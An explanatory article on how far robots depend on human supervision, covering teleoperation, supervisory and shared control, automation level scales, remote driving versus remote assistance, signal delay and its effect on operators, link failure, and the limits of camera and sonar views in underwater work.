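# Remote control or autonomy: how much human supervision robots still need

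## What separates remote control from autonomy?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, such as an arm that welds car bodies, a vehicle that inspects pipelines on the sea floor, or a taxi without a driver. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, which requires only "a degree of autonomy". Some robots are controlled from moment to moment by a distant person and others finish whole jobs with nobody watching, but most of those now at work do a mixture of the two. Where a robot falls in this range determines how good its link to a human has to be and who needs to be paying attention when something goes wrong.

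### Four ways to pick up a mug

Suppose a robot arm on wheels has to pick up a mug from a kitchen table. Somebody or something must find the mug, choose where to grip it, move the gripper there, close it, and check that the mug has left the table.

In teleoperation, a person at a distance continuously commands the robot's movements. The operator (the usual word for anyone who controls, supervises or assists a robot) looks for the mug on a screen showing the view from the robot's cameras, pushes a joystick, watches the gripper follow, corrects, closes the gripper and looks again. The robot provides the cameras and motors, and the arm stops if the operator lets go. According to *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, remote surgery works this way, and direct control lets operators react quickly to new information but requires their constant input.

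Supervisory control requires much less input from the operator, who clicks on the mug in the camera image and chooses "pick up". This is a high-level command, which names a goal or a step and leaves the movements to the robot. The robot's own controller measures the distance to the mug, moves, measures again, corrects, and tightens the gripper until a sensor registers enough force. Engineers call this cycle of measuring and correcting a closed loop, and here it runs inside the robot rather than through the operator. The operator looks at the result and picks the next step. Researchers developed supervisory control in the 1960s because delay on a long-distance link makes continuous steering very slow.

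Under shared control, the person and the robot influence the same movement simultaneously. The operator pushes the gripper towards the mug while the software keeps it level or bends its path slightly towards the handle. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* distinguishes shared control, where human input is continuous, from supervisory control, where it is intermittent. In shared control, the operator and the software each sense and decide separately, so they can conflict. In traded control, one side hands the whole job to the other. A transfer of control from the robot to a person is called a takeover.

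In autonomous operation, the robot finds the mug, chooses the grip, lifts and checks, with no human input during the task. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a 2025 review, counts a robot as fully autonomous even if a person sets its task, as long as the robot performs every action itself. One robot in that class took orders to fetch food or clean.

The border between supervisory control and autonomy depends on how much one counts as "the task". A robot that receives the single order "pick up the mug" is autonomous until it has lifted the mug. If the task is to clear the table and the operator gives a separate order for each mug, the same robot with the same software is under supervisory control. *Task-Level Authoring* describes a larger-scale case, in which operators program Mars rovers each day for a full day of autonomy.

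The mix of human and robot control can also change one task at a time. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, published in January 2026, describes kitchen robots that people command with an eye tracker and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. At the first of three settings, users steer the robot around the room, select objects by looking at them and order each action. The main change at the second setting is that users look at a landmark and the robot travels there by itself. At the third, they choose only a food or drink, and the robot does the rest.

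### From radioactive material to a ten-level scale

Remote manipulation grew out of the nuclear industry, where people had to handle radioactive material from behind shielded windows. In 1948 Raymond Goertz and Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed a pair of mechanically linked arms. The operator moved one arm, and steel tapes carried its movements to a second arm on the dangerous side. The tapes also carried forces back, so the operator could feel the far gripper touch something. Goertz's 1954 electric version removed the mechanical connection, so the two arms no longer had to be close together. The US Navy began work on underwater manipulators in 1963.

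Much of today's vocabulary comes from that undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere controlled undersea vehicles and their arms, including the sensors, control station and programming languages. Thomas Sheridan's group at MIT saw no prospect of a fully autonomous robot for undersea jobs that differ every time, and preferred to add modest computer help to machines under human control. The group also predicted that as computers took over some of the operator's functions, the remaining ones would become more demanding, and this has held up rather well.

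Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled arm that left the unpredictable parts of a job to the operator and did the well-defined parts itself. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the gripper onto the nut and started a stored program. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If it met strong resistance, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again, repeating this until weak resistance showed that the nut was free. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

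The 1978 report is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2016), Sheridan explained that the scale was a response to the popular notion at the time that a system is either automated or it isn't. At level 1, the person does everything without the computer's help. At level 5, the computer proposes one action, such as a particular grip on the mug, and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 10, it decides and acts without consulting anybody.

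A robot at level 5 halts when its operator stops paying attention, while one at level 6 carries on, even though the two levels look similar on paper.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan replied that this was never the original paper's purpose. A more serious problem is that a single number can describe a robot inaccurately. To correct this, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

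Two robots can both be at level 5 because each proposes a grip and waits for approval. The first searches the room by itself and labels every object it finds before proposing a grip. The second can't propose one until its operator has turned the camera to find the mug and outlined it by hand, so its operator needs a far better picture and has far more to do. The ten levels mainly grade how an action is chosen and barely reflect who finds the object.

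Another reason for caution, according to Parasuraman and colleagues, is that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. Both schemes are still in use. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study from June 2026, used the ten levels and the four functions together to classify what staff in fields such as manufacturing and care wanted from robots. On average, care workers wanted robots to have the least autonomy. One described a robot that takes an order and reports back before getting the next one.

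### Remote driving and remote assistance

The terms matter more for road vehicles, because lawmakers and regulators use them to decide who is driving. The standard reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5, which are unrelated to Sheridan and Verplank's ten. At Level 3, the automated system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system doesn't need that person within the conditions it was designed for, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop on its own.

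J3016 then distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a distant human steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the automated system. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, and the automated system continues to do all of the driving. SAE International's example is a car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

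Remote control differs from autonomy in who notices hazards and responds to them, not in who steers. In another of SAE International's examples, a car parks itself while its owner stands nearby, holding down a button on the key fob and watching for obstacles. If a dog runs into the car's path, the owner releases the button and the car stops. J3016 counts this as remote driving, even though the owner never steers, because a human does part of the job of noticing hazards and responding to them. A remote assistant may draw a whole new route around roadworks without becoming a driver, as long as the vehicle does all the noticing and responding along that route.

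The distinction also determines which level of automation a vehicle can be given. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) explains that a vehicle is Level 3 if a remote human has to drive it past an obstruction. If the human sends instructions and the vehicle makes the manoeuvre itself, it is Level 4. However, these levels reflect what the manufacturer intends. J3016 states that no complete set of tests could verify a level, and that a lower level does not make a system unsafe.

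The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) drafts best practices for driverless vehicles. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". In one of its examples, temporary lane markings at a construction site lead onto the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive. The car requests confirmation, an assistant checks the camera images and agrees, and the car follows the markings. BSI (2023), from the British standards body, similarly excludes driving and "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. The robotaxi company Waymo describes its own staff's role as assistance and told a US senator that they had never driven its cars remotely in on-road service, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

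On this view, a remote assistant keeps the service running and has no duty to spot danger. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts the principle and adds that frequent calls for help may be expensive without being a safety problem. He worries more about a car that fails to call when it should, because it is confused but shows no sign of it. The empty bag is also an awkward case, because if the assistant misjudges what is in it, the car drives over the contents, so that judgement seems to affect safety.

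All of this depends on the vehicle's ability to stop safely without help. J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull off the road or simply halt in its lane, so some risk remains. AVSC (2025) has since published a separate taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can stop. The idea also applies to other robots, though a safe stop is different for each. An arm holding a full mug, for example, should probably freeze with its gripper closed.

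SAE International rejects the term "teleoperation" because its meaning varies across the literature. The criticism is fair, since Wang and colleagues apply the term even to a system in which a language model turns an operator's high-level commands into movements. SAE also rejects "autonomous" because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. It calls a car that relies on communication with others for important functions "cooperative".

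### What each side brings

How much a remote operator can contribute depends on situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. In the mug example, the operator has to see that the mug is near the edge of the table, understand that it is full, and expect a spill if the gripper tilts. Someone standing in the kitchen can tell most of this at a glance, but a remote operator has to work it out from cameras and displays. An operator who joins halfway through starts with none of this knowledge.

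Sheridan's book lists what people and machines each do better. People are better at exercising judgement, generalising from particular cases and recalling relevant information from long ago. Machines' strengths include responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely. Parts of the list have aged, especially the entry on recall. Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models, and found that researchers relied on the models to interpret scenes and plan tasks. Many of these researchers still kept a person in the loop to catch unsuitable replies, breakdowns in conversation and physical risks.

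A remote operator can often make sense of a case that nobody planned for, given a working link, a good enough view and attention to spare. A robot can react at once without any of these, but it struggles with cases its builders did not prepare it for. Combining the two is harder than it sounds because remote work differs from work on site. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review from Coventry University, disputes the premise that remote operators can easily replace the standby drivers who sit in automated vehicles. It cites emerging evidence that the remote task is fundamentally different from driving in the vehicle, while some commercial plans already give one operator more than 30 vehicles to supervise.

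## What does signal delay do to a remote operator?

Remote work differs from on-site work partly because of latency, the delay before an event at one end of the link registers at the other. An operator who tips the mug sees it tip a moment later, when some of the coffee may already have spilled. A delay of a few tenths of a second makes steering harder. With a delay of a few seconds, operators have to work in steps instead of steering continuously.

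### Where the time goes

When the mug starts to slide, the camera has to finish its current frame, which takes up to 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second. A chip then compresses the video, the network carries it, the operator's computer decompresses it, and the screen shows it at its next refresh. The operator needs about a fifth of a second to react. The command then travels back over the network, and the robot's motors take time to move.

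*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) divides the delay caused by the system into two parts. Glass-to-glass latency is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the time between the operator turning the steering wheel and the vehicle responding. Their sum is the round-trip delay, excluding only the operator's reaction time.

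The network often accounts for only a small part of the total delay. Light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in a millisecond, so the length of a cable inside a building adds almost nothing. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) quotes 50 milliseconds for local cable and Wi-Fi networks and an average of 82 for a 4G connection during city driving in the United States, but doesn't state whether these are one-way or round-trip figures. It also describes a remote-driving system with a glass-to-glass (camera to screen) latency of 150 to 200 milliseconds, in which switching from cable to 4G added a median of only 36.

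Motors can add far more delay than the network. In *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) put sensors on the operator's and the vehicle's steering and found median one-way delays above 750 milliseconds, mostly due to the vehicle's steering actuator. The prototype in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* had a round-trip delay of only about 500 milliseconds over commercial 4G and 5G.

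In space, signal delay comes mostly from distance. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) puts the round trip at five to six seconds when the signal goes through relay satellites. Mars is roughly 55 to 400 million km away, so a round trip takes 6 to 44 minutes.

### Move and wait

Suppose an operator tries to steer a robot's gripper continuously toward a mug with a signal delay of several seconds. The operator moves the gripper to the right, sees nothing happen and moves it further. By the time the video shows the movement, the gripper has already passed the mug, and the correction to the left overshoots in the same way.

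Sheridan and Ferrell measured how long a simple manipulation took under delay (*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, 1963). In a second set of experiments, Ferrell found that most operators came up with the same solution without prompting (*Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, 1965). They made one movement, stopped, and waited for the picture to show the result before making the next. Ferrell named this "move-and-wait".

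The strategy makes the time for a job predictable. Say the job takes a time *T*₀ without delay and consists of *N* movements, each of which the operator must check before going on. After every movement the operator waits one round-trip delay *τ* for the picture, and then needs a short reaction time *r* to start again. The total is

*T* = *T*₀ + *N*(*τ* + *r*).

If picking up the mug takes 5 seconds without delay (*T*₀) and needs 12 checked movements (*N*), a delay of 3.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds raise the total to 5 + 12 × 3.7, or about 49 seconds. Both *T*₀ and *N* come from trials without delay, so Ferrell could use them to predict the times with delay. *N* grew with the logarithm of the ratio of distance moved to permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error added about the same number of waits.

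Ferrell's arm could only grip and move in two directions. Black, a student of Sheridan's, repeated the test with an Argonne arm that copied the full movement of the operator's arm and hand. Black delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by running one video tape through two recorders, the first to record and the second to play back. Three students stacked blocks, put a peg in a hole and fitted a plate over a peg, 360 times in all. All three adopted move-and-wait without instruction. The tasks took about ten times as long as without delay, and the time rose linearly with the number of waits.

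The extra time went mostly into the final positioning. Without delay, the students judged depth on the flat screen by moving the object quickly back and forth around the target, but they couldn't do this with a 3.5-second delay. Fitting the plate over the peg without delay was about equally easy with a wide or a narrow hole, but the narrow hole became significantly harder with the delay. The students also had trouble holding still. Breathing alone could move the control arm during a wait, so Black recommended a brake to lock it.

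With a 20-minute round trip for signals to Mars, the same 12 movements would take four hours. Mars rover operators instead send long lists of commands, and the rovers can plan parts of their own path.

### When the operator can feel the far end

Because Black had switched off the arm's force feedback, students sometimes pressed the gripper too hard against the table for it to slide. They wasted several cycles of moving and waiting before they noticed. Black suggested showing the force on a display rather than feeding it back to the operator's hand, because Ferrell had found that delayed force feedback made such arms unstable.

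Suppose the distant gripper meets a wall. For one round trip of the signal, the operator feels nothing and keeps pushing, so the gripper presses hard. When the force arrives, it throws the operator's hand back, and the gripper retreats. But the handle is still receiving forces from the earlier, harder contact, so the hand goes back too far. When those forces fade, the hand moves forward and the gripper hits the wall again, and each swing can be larger than the last.

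The swings grow because the delay adds energy. An ideal spring returns exactly the energy that someone puts into it, but a delayed spring returns more, because it pushes back too weakly while the hand moves in and too strongly while the hand moves out. For a contact of stiffness *k* and a short round-trip delay *τ*, the returning force is roughly *k*(*x* − *τv*), where *x* is the distance the hand has moved in and *v* is its velocity. The second term acts as negative friction of strength *kτ*. The movement settles down only if the real friction in the hand and the machinery is greater than *kτ*.

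With a fairly soft contact stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a 40-millisecond round trip, *kτ* is 20 newton-seconds per metre. To cancel it, a handle moving at half a metre per second would need 10 newtons of drag, about the weight of a litre of water. A stiffer contact or a longer delay would require more drag.

Control engineers found a better remedy, which is to make the link passive, so that it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. Passive systems connected in the right way form a passive whole, so if the operator and the remote surroundings also behave passively, the swings cannot keep growing. Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral Control of Teleoperators with Time Delay*, modeled the link on an ideal electrical transmission line, which delays a signal without adding energy to it. Their controllers make force and velocity travel through the link as voltage and current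 travel along such a line.

*Stable Adaptive Teleoperation* (Niemeyer and Slotine, 1991) describes the signals between operator and robot as waves. The operator's side combines the velocity *v* and the force *F* into an outgoing wave, *u* = (*bv* + *F*)/√(2*b*), and receives a returning wave, *w* = (*bv* − *F*)/√(2*b*), where *b* is a constant that the designer chooses. Multiplying out gives *u*²/2 − *w*²/2 = *Fv*, which is the power the operator puts in. Each wave therefore carries energy, and a constant delay, however long, only postpones its delivery. If the delay grows during a movement, the wave stretches and gains energy, so a network with varying delay needs a further correction.

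The drawback is a sluggish, spongy feel. For slow movements and a one-way delay *T*, the handle feels heavier by a mass of *bT*, and a rigid wall feels like a spring of stiffness *b*/*T*. With *b* at 10 newton-seconds per metre and *T* at 0.1 seconds, the handle feels 1 kg heavier and the wall seems to give by 5 cm under a push of 5 newtons. With a one-way delay of one second, the extra mass is 10 kg and the wall seems to give by half a metre under the same push. Raising *b* makes the wall feel stiffer but the handle heavier.

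### Driving on old pictures

Unlike a block on a table, a car in traffic keeps moving while its remote operator waits for the signal. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 m, a vehicle at 10 mph travels 1.3 m, and a delivery robot at 2 mph travels 0.3 m.

If a child steps into the road, a remote driver sees it late, and the command to brake then takes time to reach the car. A driver in the car who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop from 50 km/h. With a round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds, a remote driver with the same reaction time and brakes needs about 32 m.

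The distance a vehicle travels before responding is its speed multiplied by the delay, so a slower vehicle can tolerate a longer delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a test vehicle whose steering response lagged by up to 750 milliseconds, and describes the system as safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle can travel 4.2 m before it responds. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) proposes an algorithm that suggests a lower speed to the driver as the network slows down.

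A widely quoted limit of 300 milliseconds also comes from Neumeier, in an experiment he published with five colleagues in 2019. Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a simulator that added a round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds, split equally between the two directions, to the equipment's own 67 milliseconds. In a slalom around pylons, average speed fell from 20 km/h to 18 and then 15 as the delay increased, and the car wandered significantly more within its lane at the longest delay than with no added delay. On a winding road, the 300-millisecond delay did little harm. In slow parking, Neumeier found no significant difference between the delays. The drivers' median rating of their overall workload rose from 4.5 with no added delay to 7.5 and then 13.

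Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 milliseconds is low enough for skilled and trained operators. People who cite the experiment, including Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, often give its settings as 150 and 300 milliseconds without mentioning that the delay applied in both directions. A designer who takes 300 milliseconds as a one-way limit would allow twice the delay Neumeier recommended. The conclusion is partly a judgement, since the participants were ordinary drivers and some of them already struggled with the middle setting in the slalom.

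In newer experiments, problems begin at roughly the same delay, though their results differ on how much it matters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated mobile robot with a joystick, with commands delayed by up to 500 milliseconds. EEG recordings changed at delays between 100 and 200 milliseconds, and speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300. The researchers suggest a maximum of 400 milliseconds because the drivers slowed no further beyond that point. This seems a strange safety limit, since accuracy had already fallen at shorter delays.

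Drivers often fail to recognise a delay even when it affects them. In *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) had 114 people drive through simulated towns and countryside with delays of 74 to 289 milliseconds. The researchers did not tell 88 of them about the delays. Only three of those 88 mentioned a delay, and two of the three competed in online racing. Others blamed stiff brakes or their own tiredness. In two of the three simulator experiments, drivers rated their control significantly lower at the longest delay, although their measured performance hardly changed.

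In a fourth experiment, 18 people in a laboratory drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 km away, with round-trip signal delays of 155, 295 and 495 milliseconds. At 495 milliseconds, most noticed a change, and some suspected that wind was the cause. In preliminary results, mental demand and effort were significantly higher at that delay. The track had no other road users, so the experiment did not test the situation in which a late response matters most.

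Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays. Their simulator already had a round-trip delay of 413 milliseconds, and 25 drivers drove with another 100 or 300 milliseconds added. Average speed hardly changed. At the longer delay, the drivers corrected their steering more often and their crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. These results can't show that 700 milliseconds is harmless, because even the shorter delay exceeded the limit Neumeier recommends. The heart measurements are of little help because the paper reports increases in both heart rate and the time between beats, which should move in opposite directions.

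It is not clear whether a variable delay is worse than a steady one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work indicating that drivers cope better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Neumeier could not confirm this, but tested the variable delay on a different road, which weakens the comparison.

### Is the network still the problem?

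Varga and Haidegger (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* that engineers now give the network too much attention. They think 5G can meet the needs of most remote-control jobs under favourable conditions, and that the operator's skill, mental load and situation awareness, along with the design of the controls, limit performance more than the network does. They list acceptable delays of under 300 milliseconds for remote surgery and under 500 for care robots, though the force-feedback loop in surgery needs a delay of less than 10.

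Their own test involved five people who used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. The round-trip delay was below 20 milliseconds, yet performance still varied strongly with experience. Force feedback generally helped the experienced users but increased the mental load on novices. This is reasonable evidence that operators need skill even when there is almost no delay. The test cannot show whether delay or skill matters more, because nobody performed the task with a longer delay.

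*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) examined 183 cases on Las Vegas streets in which a safety driver inside the car had to step in because of the remote driver's performance. These cases were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience, and included late braking for traffic signs and impatience with other road users. More training would presumably prevent many of them. But the researchers selected cases where the driver's performance was at fault, so the count does not measure how much trouble the link caused. They also call for lower latency.

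The argument is weakest in how it measures delay. Varga and Haidegger put end-to-end latency over 5G at 10 to 50 milliseconds, while the prototype vehicle described earlier had a delay of about 500 milliseconds over commercial networks. The two figures can be consistent, because most of the difference may come from cameras, video processing and steering motors. If so, a faster steering motor might help that vehicle more than a faster network, which would make little difference.

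Average delays also obscure the rare long ones, which Varga and Haidegger name as a bottleneck for remote driving. Neumeier concluded from measurements on German roads that the network's variability makes it hard to use remote driving at all times. Upload speed is also a problem. Zhang, a researcher, explains in the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles* that commercial 5G networks mainly improve download speeds, whereas a remotely driven car has to upload video.

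### When the link fails

A robot can't distinguish a long delay from a dead link, because in both cases it detects only that no message has come. Engineers therefore have the operator's station send a short signal many times a second, and the robot stops by itself if none arrives before a deadline. With a deadline of half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m before it starts to brake and another 14 m before it stops. A shorter deadline reduces that distance but makes the car brake for shorter gaps in the mobile network.

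A cable avoids many of these gaps. Undersea robots usually have one because radio waves fade within metres in seawater. Sound carries much further but travels at only about 1,500 metres per second, so an acoustic signal takes four seconds to reach a robot 3 km down and return, longer than a direct radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. But cables drag, snag and break. In October 2011 operators had to leave the Japanese robot Quince in a damaged reactor building at Fukushima Daiichi after its communication cable failed.

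An attacker can also jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the commands. Many small drones respond to a lost signal by hovering, landing or flying back to their starting point. Flying back usually depends on satellite navigation, which an attacker can jam as well. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have turned to drones that receive commands through an optical fibre unreeled behind them, so radio jamming cannot cut them off.

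Spacecraft rely on stored lists of timed commands, which controllers send up and the spacecraft carries out without contact. If it receives no signal for a set period, often several days, it switches to its backup radio in case the main one has failed. Stored commands work well where little else is moving, but on a busy street, a list of steering commands would be out of date within a second or so.

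A road vehicle that loses its link to the operator has to stop automatically, which requires some autonomy. If the link fails in a bend or on a level crossing, braking in a straight line could be worse than driving on. The car has to find its lane and choose a place to stop using its own sensors, even if a person was doing all the driving a second earlier.

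## Why is it hard to work a robot through its cameras, above all in murky water?

Besides delay, the causes of poor performance in remote control include narrow views, flat pictures, confusing camera angles and the loss of bodily sensation. *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (Chen, Haas and Barnes, 2007) identified these causes in a review of more than 150 papers. The researchers expected remote control to remain an important fallback even for robots that mostly run themselves, so these problems also matter for autonomous machines.

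### What the picture leaves out

A camera with a 60-degree field of view shows a strip only about 1.2 metres wide at a distance of one metre. Operators compare this to looking through a soda straw. When the arm on wheels reaches for the mug, the chair leg next to its left wheel is outside the picture, and the operator has to remember it is there. A wide-angle lens shows more but bends straight lines. Varga and Haidegger point out that raw feeds from extra cameras can increase the operator's mental load unless somebody combines them well.

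The picture is also flat, so a mug half a metre away looks the same size as a mug twice as big at one metre. Someone in the kitchen can tell them apart by using both eyes and moving their head slightly, but an operator with a single fixed camera has to rely on shadows, overlaps or knowing how big mugs usually are. That knowledge doesn't help with a rock or a crack in a pipe, which has no usual size.

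Remote operators can't feel a robot tilt, slip or bump into things, as drivers inside a vehicle can. Because the camera tilts with the robot, a slope can look like flat ground, and some operators have not noticed that their robot had rolled over. Contact is just as hard to see, as Black's students found when they pressed the gripper too hard against the table.

The camera may not face the way the operator expects. If it faces the arm from the far side of the table, a push to the right moves the gripper to the left on the screen. People can get used to a fixed reversal. A camera on the robot's wrist is harder to get used to because it turns with the wrist, so the relation between the operator's hand movements and the picture keeps changing.

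On land, all of these gaps affect judgements about whether a robot can cross a patch of ground. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tele-Traversability* that researchers have mostly treated this as a question about the robot and the terrain, and neglected the operator. Suppose a robot comes to a grassy bank. Its sensors measure the slope and the slip of its wheels, but may register tall grass as a wall. The operator recognises the grass at once but has to guess the slope from a flat picture. The operator may therefore reject a route that the robot classifies as safe, or the reverse.

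Feng and colleagues propose several measures of this disagreement. One compares the operator's threshold *τ*ₕ with the robot's threshold *τ*ᵣ:

*A* = 1 − |*τ*ₕ − *τ*ᵣ| / Δ*τ*,

where Δ*τ* is the range of the scale and *A* cannot fall below zero. If the operator refuses slopes above 15 degrees, the robot refuses slopes above 25, and the scale covers 40 degrees, *A* is 0.75. A high score only means that the two agree, and both could be wrong about a ditch under the grass. The survey has no experiment to show whether a better score leads to safer driving.

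### Why brighter lamps can make things worse

Camera images get worse underwater. A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is an underwater robot that a pilot drives from a ship or the shore through a cable called a tether. The tether carries power and communication, according to *Comparative assessment of human machine interfaces*, so delay is usually a smaller problem than poor image quality. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics*, a review by Abdullah, Blow and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), reports that over 75% of subsea missions still rely on teleoperation.

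Water absorbs light, especially red light, and suspended sediment scatters it. *SonarSweep* (2025) uses a standard formula for the result:

*I* = *J T*ᵈ + *B*(1 − *T*ᵈ).

Here *J* is the brightness an object would have with no water in the way, *T* is the share of light that survives each metre, *d* is the distance in metres, and *B* is the brightness of the background. As distance increases, the first term shrinks and the second, the haze, grows. In mildly turbid coastal water, *T* is 0.75 for red light and 0.87 for green. At 2.5 metres, 49% of the red light and 71% of the green are left. At 5 metres, only 24% and 50% are left, and haze has replaced the rest.

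A stronger lamp helps in clear, dark water, but in murky water it also lights up the particles between the camera and the target. Light must travel five metres to reach a target 2.5 metres away and return, while particles just in front of the lens send light back after a few centimetres. Doubling the lamp's power doubles the light from both the target and the particles, so the target stands out no better. The nearest particles may then overload the camera, leaving glare and large blind spots. Drivers have the same trouble with full-beam headlights in fog. Mounting the lamps well to the side of the camera reduces the glare, because their beams then cross less of the water directly in front of the lens.

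The vehicle can also make the water murkier. Near a soft seabed, its thrusters stir up silt. Pilots often make the vehicle slightly buoyant for this reason, so that the thrusters push water upwards, away from the seabed, to hold it down. This doesn't help once the work begins, because digging, drilling and scraping growth off a structure also raise clouds.

### Holding still in a current

To turn a valve, a pilot has to hold the vehicle still in moving water, but video barely shows a current. When the valve slides left on the screen, the cause may be the current, a pull from the tether or the pilot's last command.

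The tether can pull hard on the vehicle. A current of half a metre per second flowing across 100 metres of cable one centimetre thick produces about 150 newtons of drag, equal to the weight of 15 kg. The vehicle and the ship share this load. Doubling the current's speed quadruples the drag. The cable can also catch on a structure behind the vehicle, where the pilot cannot see.

Working the arm also disturbs the vehicle, because when the gripper pushes on the valve, the valve pushes the vehicle away. The operator often has to control the arm one joint at a time, while somebody keeps the vehicle in place and watches the sonar and the tether. Many crews therefore have one person pilot the vehicle and another work the arm. *Enhancing Subsea ROV Operations* (Xia, McSweeney and colleagues, 2025) describes pilots working with a co-pilot or sensor specialist, and cites an earlier study in which pilots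 collected samples better when a teammate provided a second viewpoint.

Xia and colleagues also surveyed people in the industry, and 40 of the 142 companies and individuals they contacted completed the survey. About 84% agreed that the controls needed to be more user-friendly, and 60% found the training inadequate. These percentages are rough, because only a fifth of respondents said they were frontline pilots, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

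Automatic station-keeping takes over part of this work. The pilot orders the vehicle to hover, and its controller measures and corrects drift. The sensors typically include a depth gauge, motion sensors and a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound off the seabed and calculates the vehicle's speed from the change in the echo's pitch. None of these needs a clear picture. But the Doppler log needs echoes from the seabed, and the controller can't detect that a tether has snagged, only that the vehicle is out of position. Abdullah and colleagues describe station-keeping but don't measure how much it helps a pilot.

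### Seeing with sound

Imaging sonar sends out pulses of sound and builds a picture from the echoes. It works in complete darkness, and *Target Height Estimation Using a Single Acoustic Camera* (2024) attributes its success in murky water to the longer wavelength of sound, which lets the waves pass around particles. At 1.2 megahertz, a sound wave in water is about 1.25 millimetres long, more than 2,000 times the wavelength of green light.

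However, such a sonar measures distance and direction but not height. The sonar in *Sonar-MASt3R* (Phung and Camilli, 2026) has a beam that spans 20 degrees from top to bottom. Two metres away, the beam is 70 centimetres tall, and echoes from the same distance and direction land on the same spot in the picture, whatever their height. Sonar images also don't show colour or the writing on a label.

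People have to learn to read sonar. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* (2025) tested a different kind of sonar display, which plots direction against time. A visual aid made the data easier to understand, but some people who trained with it came to rely on it too much.

Image restoration starts from the camera picture instead. The software estimates the haze, subtracts it, and divides what remains by *T*ᵈ to restore the colours. At 5 metres in the mildly turbid water described above, this multiplies both the red signal and the camera's noise by more than four. It cannot recover a detail that the sediment has completely hidden. A picture that looks better to a pilot may also be worse for a machine. Phung and Camilli found to their surprise that their image-matching network performed worse on colour-corrected pictures, so they corrected the colours only after matching,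 for display.

Their own system combines sonar and camera data into a three-dimensional model. A robot arm first sweeps a sonar over the scene to build a coarse model from five-centimetre blocks. It then brings a camera close to each object, and the network works out the object's shape from pairs of pictures. The camera can recover the shape of a mug but not its true size, so the software takes the scale from the sonar.

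Phung and Camilli tested the system on ten objects in a tank, stirring up sediment in stages to raise the water's turbidity from below 0.5 to 12.4 NTU, a unit based on how much light the water scatters. They compared the system with two programs that used only the camera. One already produced an incomplete model at 2.6 NTU, and the other failed at 11.3. At 12.4, neither produced anything, while the combined system still found five of the ten objects.

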